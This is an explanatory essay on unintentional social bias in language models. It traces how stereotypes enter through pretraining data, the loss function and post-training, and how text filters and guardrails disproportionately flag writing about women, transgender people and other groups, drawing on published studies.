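# Unintentional bias in language models and how it stereotypes and excludes people

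## What bias, intent and harm mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do tools that sort job applications, summarise documents or screen online posts. The models learn from human-written text, which is full of assumptions about men and women, races, religions, ages and accents. A model can pick up those assumptions and then describe, judge or serve people differently because of the group they belong to, or seem to belong to. When such differences are systematic, they are called social bias. Much of this bias arises without anyone at the company that built the model wanting it, and people disagree about how much the lack of intent excuses it.

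### From web text to product

Work on a model begins with a corpus, the text it will learn from. Few leading developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step behind the institute's models of the same name. The institute started with 252.6 billion web documents. It used a blocklist of addresses to remove spam and adult sites, further rules to remove pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and a language detector to keep only pages containing English. That left 38.8 billion documents, which fell to 9.7 billion after duplicates were removed.

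The team then gave each page a quality score. The scoring program had been trained to distinguish good text, mostly chatbot conversations and answers to questions, from ordinary web pages, so a high score meant that a page resembled a certain kind of helpful prose. In one of the team's illustrations, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Each of these steps has a sensible engineering reason, but each is also a decision about whose writing the model will learn from, and how often.

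The model then goes through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Olmo 3 went through nearly six trillion tokens this way. During this process, links between words, including links between groups and traits, build up in the model's numbers. *Notice On Model Training* (2024), a plain-language account from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete.

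A model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to. Developers show the model example answers, then pairs of answers with one marked as better, or they have people rate what it writes. Anthropic's reviewers judge answers on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs. That is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in earlier training, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate takes over 90 percent of the computing. But post-training determines much of how the model talks to people, so the preferences of a fairly small number of raters and example-writers have a wide influence.

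Finally, a company puts the model into a product and writes instructions, usually called a system prompt, that the model receives before each conversation. These instructions change the product's behaviour without changing the model itself. For that reason, the UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, calls them the most accessible place to reduce bias. The company that writes them, the deployer, is often not the company that trained the model. A bias in the finished product may therefore have come from the corpus, the filters, the raters or the instructions, and different people control each.

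### Accurate and still biased

Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly to mean systematic error against a stated target, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the assumptions behind fairness research, applies the idea to training data, where statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it is. Whether data are biased in this sense depends on what they are meant to measure. Even if arrest records count every arrest correctly, they miscount crimes, and where the police discriminate, the error is larger for some races than for others.

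A model can have no statistical bias and still be socially biased. Suppose the pronoun after "the doctor" is "he" nine times in ten in some corpus, and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9, so it has no error relative to the corpus. Suppose also that nine in ten doctors in the country are men, so the corpus is accurate. If a hospital uses the model to draft letters about its doctors without telling it their sex, women will get the wrong pronoun in nine letters out of ten, and men in one out of ten. If the product always picks the most probable word, it will call every doctor "he", and all the errors will be in letters about women.

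More data won't fix this, because the data were right. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues that an algorithm can reinforce an inequality by reproducing it accurately. Somebody has to decide whether the model should instead ask, write "they" or repeat the doctor's name, and that is a judgement about how to treat people. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and complained that many of them skip this judgement, although analysing bias is "an inherently normative process". Some differences in treatment harm nobody. For example, good advice about prostate screening depends on the patient's sex. A critic who objects to a difference therefore has to say whom it harms and how.

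### Portrayal and shares

Blodgett and colleagues classify harms using a distinction from earlier work by Barocas, Crawford and others. One category, representational harm, comes from portraying a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or from leaving it out. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which criticizes ever larger models trained on uncurated web text, gives the mild example of writing "women doctors" as if the word "doctor" alone excluded women. No one loses a job over the phrase, but it implies that doctors are normally men, and a model that has learned the habit will repeat it to people who ask for a story set in a hospital.

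Allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of something valuable, such as jobs, care, accurate information or opportunities to speak. Toxicity detectors, which score posts for offensiveness, can contribute to this harm. Studies reviewed by Blodgett and colleagues found that these detectors score tweets with features of African American English, a variety spoken mainly by Black people in the United States, as more offensive than tweets without them. A platform that deletes posts based on these scores could therefore delete more posts by speakers of African American English, though the studies measured the difference in scores, not deletions. The same bias can also cause representational harm, because it labels a way of speaking as offensive even if no posts are deleted.

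It matters which harm a study has measured. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers published up to May 2020. Thirty gave allocative harm as one reason for caring about bias, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers commonly found a stereotype in a system and then pointed to a hiring tool that might one day inherit it, which is weak evidence about who gets hired. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as bad in its own right, whether or not it affects decisions such as hiring.

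### What the developer knew and wanted

The developer of a language model may have intended a social bias in it, known about the bias and tolerated it, failed to check for a bias it could have foreseen, or had no reasonable way to foresee it.

Intentional bias is the simplest kind to describe. A deployer may write standing instructions telling the model to present one group favourably, or a developer may pick training examples for the same purpose. The motive may be hostile, commercial or well-meaning. Anthropic, a developer, has acknowledged that language models acquire biases and opinions in training "both intentionally and inadvertently" (quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, 2024).

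A story that Blodgett and colleagues retell from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* (2019) illustrates bias that a developer knows of and tolerates. An Apple employee was working on speech recognition for Siri, and the team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market. Nobody in the story wants the product to fail Black customers, but the boss hears of the gap and decides that fixing it is not worth the money. The story is weak evidence about Apple because it is a second-hand account from one unnamed person, and it concerns speech recognition rather than language models.

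The filter used to select training data for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a case of bias that was foreseeable but went unchecked. OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web pages resembling a reference set of Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Bender and colleagues cite surveys in which 67 percent of US Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29, while women and girls made up at most 15 percent of Wikipedia's editors. They say the filter removed gibberish, but what else it removed is "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". The survey figures do not prove a skew, since Reddit's users chose the links and mostly did not write the pages, but they were a reason to check whether the filter would discard writing by people outside those groups.

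Developers can test for bias and still miss some of it, because they have to choose which groups to test for. Bender and colleagues observe that audits generally start from attributes that US law protects, such as race and gender as Americans understand them. The distinctions that matter differ between cultures, and a test that covers only race and gender does not check for bias about caste. Measuring tools can also be inaccurate. Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave sentences higher scores merely because they contained words that identify marginalised groups.

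Unintentional bias is social bias that no developer or deployer aimed to produce, though courts have their own tests of intent, which draw the lines elsewhere. It includes bias that developers or deployers tolerated, didn't check for, or didn't foresee. A bias can move between these categories. Once a researcher has published a paper on an unforeseen bias, a developer that reads it and ships the next version unchanged is tolerating that bias. Outsiders see only the output, so they can't tell a tolerated stereotype from an unnoticed one without internal records or a good deal of inference.

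### The objection to "unintentional"

One objection to a category that includes both the Siri story and an honest oversight is that calling a bias an accident draws attention away from people's decisions about data, labour and testing, which they could have made differently. The idea is older than language models. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of bias in databases of facts, takes from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 work the view that bias can come from existing social prejudice or from the design of the system itself. Together, Blodgett and colleagues and Bender and colleagues supply most of the case against the word "unintentional", though it is not the main target of either group.

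Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for what happens when a developer collects so much text that nobody can afterwards say what is in it. They recommend budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers. On this view, a developer that collects the whole web and is later surprised by the contents chose not to know what was in its data.

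Blodgett and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Sap and others with annotators, the people who label examples for software to learn from. Some annotators received a note about possible dialect differences before they judged whether tweets were offensive. They were significantly less likely to mark tweets with features of African American English as offensive than annotators who judged the same tweets without the note. A detector trained on the labels made without the note would therefore have been more biased because of a difference in the annotators' instructions.

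Bias can also come from how developers test a model. Nearly all the papers in the 2020 survey looked for the source of bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked at its data, but only a few examined how developers had defined the task, instructed annotators or chosen the measure of success. Olmo 3 shows why the measure matters. Ettinger and colleagues set the proportions of topics in their corpus by training many small models and favouring the mix predicted to score best on question answering, mathematics and code. The resulting mix leans heavily towards science and software. Those scores don't measure whether it helps or harms any given group.

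Developers can fairly say that some bias will get through, but no particular bias is inevitable. *AI Insights* calls bias in language models "fundamentally unavoidable" because they learn from human writing. Nobody can read the whole corpus first, since reading Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents at one second per page would take about 300 years. But *AI Insights* also tells organisations to block the release of a model whose measured bias exceeds a set threshold. Olmo 3 shows that a developer can publish its data and the code for its filters at this scale, which at least lets other people examine them.

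In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that once the company decides to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". They add that training methods remain imperfect and imprecise. They are discussing the model's personality and sense of itself, but their reasoning seems to apply to stereotypes too.

A developer can be at fault for a bias it never wanted, most plainly when it knew about the bias and did nothing. That is not a strong reason to drop the distinction between intentional and unintentional bias, because the remedies differ. A deployer that wrote a slanted instruction can delete it. A deployer that tolerates a known bias needs a customer, a regulator or a court to make ignoring it expensive. A team that never thought of caste needs someone to raise the subject before it can test for caste bias,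 and blaming the team for a choice it did not know it was making will not produce that test.

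## How stereotypes enter during training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict its training text accurately, so a model trained on skewed text learns to make skewed predictions. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked bias across more than 780 checkpoints (saved versions) of openly published models. Most of the stereotyping they could measure in their main model appeared in about the first 7 percent of pretraining, and later stages barely changed the overall bias score.

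### What the loss favours

Engineers call the quantity that training pushes down the loss. At each position in the text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its loss there is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. For a corpus of N tokens, the loss is the average over all positions:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

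Take a toy corpus of 100 sentences about a nurse. The next pronoun is "she" in 80 of them and "he" in 20, and nothing earlier in any sentence gives the nurse's sex. The model can't tell the sentences apart, so it has to use one probability, q, for "she" in all of them, which leaves 1 − q for "he". Its average loss on the pronoun is:

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.8. The curve bends upward everywhere, so that is its lowest point, with a loss of 0.50. An even-handed model with q = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and training will push it towards 0.8. A model that exaggerates the imbalance also has a higher loss (0.64 at q = 0.95), and one that gives "she" a probability of 1 has an infinite loss the first time "he" appears. The loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the corpus's proportions exactly.

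The model also learns that "he" nearly always follows when a sentence has already called the nurse Tom. The 80 percent applies when the text doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, such as when someone asks for a story about a nurse and gives no other details.

Software can exaggerate the skew afterwards, when it turns the probabilities into words. If it always picks the most likely word, as in the hospital example where every doctor became "he", the 80 percent becomes 100 percent. Many products use a milder setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of "she" stays at 80 percent when T is 1, but rises to 88 percent when T is 0.7 and 94 percent when T is 0.5.

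In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) saw this effect in a real model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 (parameters are a model's internal numbers). They asked it for stories about workers in various occupations, without stating the workers' gender, at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1. For most occupations, the model made the worker female more often than US employment figures would suggest. Raising the temperature lowered the odds of a female character.

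Real models can also exaggerate patterns in their training data even when temperature isn't the cause. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared an earlier model, OLMo 7B, with Dolma, the corpus it was trained on. They searched Dolma for 220 occupations, took up to 100,000 documents for each, and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, and women were less represented in the text than in the US workforce. The corpus was therefore socially biased and, if meant to describe the workforce, also statistically biased.

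Thaler and colleagues then had the model and two post-trained versions of it write more than three million long-form responses about the same jobs. The average occupation was 25 percentage points from an even gender split in Dolma (for example, 75 percent men and 25 percent women) and 35 points from it in the pretrained model's texts. Part of that increase may come from the counting method, because they discarded any generated text that mentioned both genders, which can make a skew look larger.

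Changing how the model picked words made little practical difference. That fits the toy example better than it may seem to, because two of the settings tested only cut off unlikely words, and both would keep a "he" that has a 20 percent chance. The tests did not include always picking the likeliest word.

### Measuring the company words keep

Researchers found stereotypes in word statistics before modern chatbots existed. *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Simple arithmetic on these lists completed the analogy in the title. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) then showed that embeddings reproduce associations psychologists find in people, such as men's names with careers and women's names with family.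 Early attempts to remove the bias subtracted a "gender direction" from the lists, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that this mostly hid the bias, since stereotyped words still clustered together.

Yahia and colleagues measure such associations directly in the corpus, with a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

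PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences. "Nurse" is in 100 of them, "she" in 2,000 and "he" in 4,000. If the words were unrelated, "nurse" and "she" would share about 20 sentences. They share 80, four times as many, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 4 = 2. "Nurse" and "he" would share about 40 by chance but share only 20, so their PMI is log₂ ½ = −1. The difference, 3, measures how much more strongly "nurse" is associated with "she" than with "he" in this corpus, after allowing for "he" being more common.

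The study does the same with sentences that express a stereotype. For a sentence about lazy people in Italy, it subtracts the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". Two words count as occurring together if they are within 40 words of each other, regardless of what the text means, so an article complaining that foreigners wrongly call Italians lazy adds to the total just as an insult does.

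### The early rise

The main models in the study are OLMo 2, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Pythia, an older family. Both have public training data and checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues tested them mainly on two sets of sentences. The revised English version of CrowS-Pairs they used has 1,677 pairs that typically differ only in the group they mention, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. StereoSet usually keeps the group and changes the description. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), a study of both benchmarks, gives the example of girls being more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. The third option is included to check that the model can tell sense from nonsense.

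These tests calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence, adjust for length, and report the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable. A score of 50 is supposed to mean no overall preference.

Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1 before training to 59.7 at the end of pretraining. Nearly two-thirds of that rise came in the first 10,000 steps, about half of one percent of the run. By 130,000 steps, or 6.8 percent of the run, the score had reached 58.1.

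| CrowS-Pairs category (number of pairs) | Untrained | Step 10,000 | End of pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,677) | 46.1 | 54.9 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Race or colour (508) | 52.6 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Gender (320) | 56.9 | 59.7 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Nationality (216) | 38.4 | 46.3 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Religion (111) | 20.7 | 34.2 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Sexual orientation (93) | 28.0 | 40.9 | 44.1 | 40.9 |
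| Disability (65) | 52.3 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 |

The untrained model in the first column has random weights and has learned nothing about religion, yet it rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely in only 21 percent of the religion pairs. A likely reason is that it finds all tokens about equally probable, so the sentence that the software split into fewer tokens for its length wins. Fifty percent is therefore a poor neutral baseline for a single category. Training raised the religion score by 23 points, to 44, which still looks slightly anti-stereotyped. It raised the gender score by only 9 points, to 66, which looks much worse.

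The model was also learning English over the same period. Yahia and colleagues tracked how well it guessed the last word of a passage. It typically gave the right word a probability of 7 percent at step 10,000 and 21 percent at the end of pretraining. Across checkpoints, this skill and the CrowS-Pairs score correlate at about 0.9. The correlation alone is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that climb quickly and then level off will correlate.

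The comparison with the corpus is better evidence. At each checkpoint, the researchers tested whether the model leaned more towards the stereotype on sentences with larger PMI differences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. In the untrained models there was no relation. From step 2,000 onwards the relation was positive in both model families and on both benchmarks, and in OLMo 2 it stayed fairly steady through the later stages. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that a model learns stereotypes and fluent English from the same word patterns, which is what one would expect from the toy example.

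The result is still a correlation, because nobody in the study changed how often "Italy" and "lazy" appear together and retrained the model. A factor that the adjustments missed could explain some of the correlation.

### Other seeds and other data

Training depends partly on chance, because a number called the random seed sets the model's starting values and the order in which it goes through the text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds. The models' bias scores followed similar curves during training, and their final CrowS-Pairs scores ran from 48.8 to 52.8. Scores for physical appearance ran from 45.8 to 65.3, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the extremes differ by 14 pairs. The seed that came closest to 50 on one benchmark was not the closest on the other, so a developer could not sensibly reduce bias by trying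 seeds until one scored well.

They also tested 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a different data recipe. Some recipes used different web collections, some mixed two, and others left out a source or kept only pages that passed a quality filter. All 25 models scored above 50 on both benchmarks.

Removing Reddit, whose users are young and mostly male, from one training corpus made little difference to overall bias scores. The CrowS-Pairs score went from 56.2 to 56.3 and the StereoSet score from 61.0 to 60.4, both well within the margin of error. Gender scores moved closer to 50 on both benchmarks, while race scores rose on one and fell on the other. The stereotypes are evidently not confined to Reddit.

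Quality filters had mixed effects as well. Keeping only the tenth of pages that one filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. The lowest score, 52.0, came from keeping about 3 percent of a corpus using a filter designed to find educational text, compared with 59.2 for the unfiltered corpus. That drop is larger than the whole spread between the ten seeds, so it is probably real, but the same filter lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points.

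Data may still matter despite these results, because all the recipes draw on huge amounts of ordinary English, mostly from the web, and none was designed to break particular associations. Toxicity filters, which target offensive text, create other problems for the groups that such text mentions.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, OLMo 2 goes through a shorter stage on selected text and then post-training. The 1B model's overall score was 59.7 both before and after these two stages, but its category scores moved in different directions. The score for race fell by 3 points, and the score for nationality rose by almost 5.

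Yahia and colleagues also used StereoSet sentences to study the models' internals. They added random noise to the internal numbers representing the group word, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then put the original numbers back one place at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. Numbers copied from the pretrained model into its post-trained version, or the other way round, restored the preference about as well as the model's own. Post-training had left the stored associations almost intact, which is not very surprising, since it had hardly altered the models' parameters.

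Swapping the later training data is a more direct test of where a bias comes from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models and finetuned each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. Most of these were biases of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", though stereotyping was among them. The experiment supports the view that pretraining matters most, but more evidence is needed to extend that conclusion to gender or racial bias.

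Post-training appears to have a much larger effect when models write freely. Gadhia and colleagues had Olmo 3 write 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. By the end of post-training, the odds that the character was a woman were 3.14 times those in the pretrained model. An increase of that size would raise the share of women in an occupation from 50 to 76 percent. The occupations stayed in the same order, with secretaries the most likely to be women and carpenters the least. Some hiring tests have found a similar tilt towards women.

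Word counts do not explain this change. The instruction examples contain only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, and most of the workers they mention in the 15 occupations are men. Thaler and colleagues, who also found that post-training increased the number of women, offer a possible explanation. In the answer pairs used for one of their models, the answers marked as better were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones. A model could learn from that difference to write about women more often, even though both sets of answers mention men more. Thaler and colleagues did not test this by retraining.

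Post-training can change how often women appear in a model's stories but leave its ranking of jobs by gender largely unchanged. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers must intervene during pretraining to reduce bias effectively. Their evidence supports this for the associations their sentence tests detect, but post-training also affects what users get when they ask for a story about an engineer.

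### How far to trust the sentence pairs

Both benchmarks had drawn criticism well before this study. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and new co-authors examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, including these two. They found that the benchmarks often don't make clear what they measure, and that many rest on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. *Blind Men and the Elephant* agrees that both contain considerable noise, and it cleans them up before using them.

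*CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, reports that human checkers validated only 80 percent of a sample of its pairs and 62 percent of a sample from StereoSet. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that CrowS-Pairs concentrates on American stereotypes and that short, isolated sentences can't capture bias that depends on context.

The noise experiment gives another reason for caution, because adding noise to the group word in OLMo 2 1B removed only about 40 percent of the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence in the gender items. Some of the remaining preference may come from traces of the word that survived the noise. Some is probably not a stereotype but a preference for one description over the other, regardless of whom it describes.

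Yahia and colleagues also tried a different kind of test, a set of multiple-choice questions called BBQ, but it did not help much because the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter regardless of the question. A model that does this can get a bias score near zero even if it shows plenty of bias elsewhere.

It would therefore be a mistake to read 59.7 as the amount of bias in a model, or to use such scores to rank religion against disability or choose between two data recipes that are a point apart. The early rise is more reliable, because every checkpoint was tested on the same sentences. Flawed pairs could still contribute to it, since a model learning English will come to prefer the more natural sentence. But naturalness doesn't readily explain why the preference follows the corpus's associations after adjustment for word frequency and length. The occupational results from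 Thaler and colleagues and from Gadhia and colleagues also don't depend on sentence pairs.

Model size also limits these findings. The largest model in Yahia and colleagues' study has 13 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from models with about one billion or fewer, far below the leading commercial systems. The loss works the same way at any size, but a larger model can use more of the context, and we can't tell from these experiments how much that weakens or sharpens a stereotype. Researchers could test the corpus's role directly by evening out the pronouns around "nurse" in one copy of a corpus, leaving another copy unchanged, training a model on each, and comparing the two models. The 25 recipes show that researchers can already train matched models at the billion-parameter scale.

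## Text filters that remove mentions of minority groups

Developers filter training text partly to keep out slurs, threats and pornography. The filters also catch a lot of harmless text, and some of them flag sentences about women or transgender people more often than sentences about men or cisgender (not transgender) people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these filters on sentences from the web. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check messages for safety while a chatbot is in use. The bias follows from how these tools decide what to flag, and nothing suggests that their makers wanted to remove anyone.

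### How the tools decide

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of banned words that software checks against each word on a page. Google's researchers used one to filter C4, a web corpus on which they trained a model called T5, and removed every page that contained a listed word. Their list was Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-photo company had written to keep such words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock calls the choice of words subjective and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, where wrongly banning a word loses the user one suggestion, but in a corpus the same mistake removes whole pages from the training data.

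A filter with "sex" on its blocklist would delete a clinic's entire page for containing the harmless sentence "The clinic offers sex education to gay teenagers." Pages about sexual health or same-sex marriage use words like "sex" for ordinary reasons, so a blocklist can remove a good deal of writing about gay people even if "gay" is not on it.

A toxicity classifier learns from examples instead. People label comments as toxic or harmless, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores, which run from 0 to 1, fit the labels. A filter then removes any text that scores above a cutoff. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked on a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments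 but only 0.5 percent of all comments, and 9.6 percent of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training comments had the same toxic share, then:

P(toxic | "gay") = (0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A crude classifier that weighed words one at a time would therefore start the clinic sentence at 0.58. Suppose "sex" raises the score, and "clinic" and "education" together lower it by the same amount. The score would stay at 0.58, so a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would remove the sentence and one with a cutoff of 0.8 would keep it.

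Better classifiers use combinations of words and can learn that "gay" is harmless in most settings, but only if their training data includes enough harmless examples of the word. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless samples from Wikipedia articles, which needed no new labelling. On test sentences built around identity words, the chance that a toxic sentence received a higher toxicity score than a harmless one rose slightly, from 95.2 to 96.0 percent, and accuracy on ordinary comments barely fell.

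A guardrail is usually a language model that checks a message against a set of forbidden categories and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". It can use more context than a word list, though not reliably. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested filters on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies condemning it, and on hateful sentences that contain no slur or swear word. In English, a word list flagged 53 percent of the harmless sentences and missed 61 percent of the hateful ones. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged 26 percent and missed 9 percent. In Arabic, it missed 63 percent of the hateful sentences. Two of the three researchers work for a moderation company, and the guardrails they tested were designed to judge requests to chatbots, so the figures may understate how well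 guardrails do that job.

### Who gets flagged

Stranisci and colleagues started with 102,727 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and searched them for sentences that mention people by gender or region. They searched for words such as nationalities and for the names of people whose details they could look up.

The four filters were the Shutterstock list, a list of slurs called Hatebase, and two classifiers. One classifier comes from the recipe for the Dolma corpus, and the other, HateBERT, was trained on text from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group that each tool flagged.

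| Tool | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

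Four of the seven tools flagged mentions of transgender people at least about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged both at nearly the same rate. Llama Guard and MD-Judge also flagged mentions of non-binary people no more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups.

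The four tools with the gap may be reacting to sexual vocabulary. Two of the guardrails agreed fairly well with the Shutterstock list about which sentences to flag, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while Llama Guard scored 0.25. None of the guardrails agreed much with the other three filters.

Sexual vocabulary probably also explains much of the Central American result, the most extreme in the audit. Nearly all of those sentences contained a word from the Shutterstock list. A few adult sites that repeat a nationality on every page could produce such a figure, but the paper gives no explanation or sentence count. The result is therefore weak evidence that filters delete ordinary writing about Guatemala or Honduras.

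All these rates come from 72,659 sentences that, according to the paper, at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how often the filters flag sentences across the whole web. Counting only flagged sentences can also reverse a comparison between groups. For example, if there were 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, the filters together might flag 100 about the first, including 77 flagged by the word list, and 200 about the second, including 97 flagged by the word list. The word list's rate among flagged sentences would be higher for the first group (77 percent against about 49 percent), but its rate among all sentences would be higher for the second (9.7 percent against 7.7 percent).

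The figures also appear inconsistent. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates should add up to at least 100 percent for each group, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77 percent. Different cutoffs at different stages of the work might explain this, but the paper doesn't mention any.

An earlier study avoids the selection problem for women. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of named people in Common Crawl before and after filtering. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men. The gap in unselected text is therefore one or two mentions in a hundred. Developers intended some of these removals,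 since the most common occupation among the Western women removed by the filters was pornographic actor. Other matches are harder to defend, such as "blacks" and "married to", which were among the five most frequent for the Hatebase list. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not count transgender people separately, so it is unclear how much of the gap in the later audit would remain in unselected text.

### What two readers would have kept

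Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and marked which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a description of how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it, and one student noted that removing it would lose useful health information.

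These figures are not error rates, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed. The sample therefore probably contains less of the blatant abuse that every tool catches. The students also had to consider what harm removal might do, which most toxicity labelling leaves out. They gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, but two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was a moderate 0.46.

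The students' reasons show that decisions about what to remove depend heavily on the reader. They recommended removing one advertisement for sex work because it objectified the workers, but keeping another, for call girls in Hyderabad, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Many people would remove both. Stranisci and colleagues don't break the results down by group, so we can't tell whether the extra flags on transgender mentions were mistakes. Still, the students' answers make it likely that the tools flag a good deal of text that reasonable people would keep.

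### Earlier warnings

Dodge, Sap and colleagues described the problem years before this audit in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They compared C4 with a copy made without the blocklist and found that the list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages. Those pages held about a fifth of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31 percent were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

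The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found that 22 percent of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. They recommended against using blocklists on web corpora, so a developer who has used one since then can't easily claim that the result was unforeseeable.

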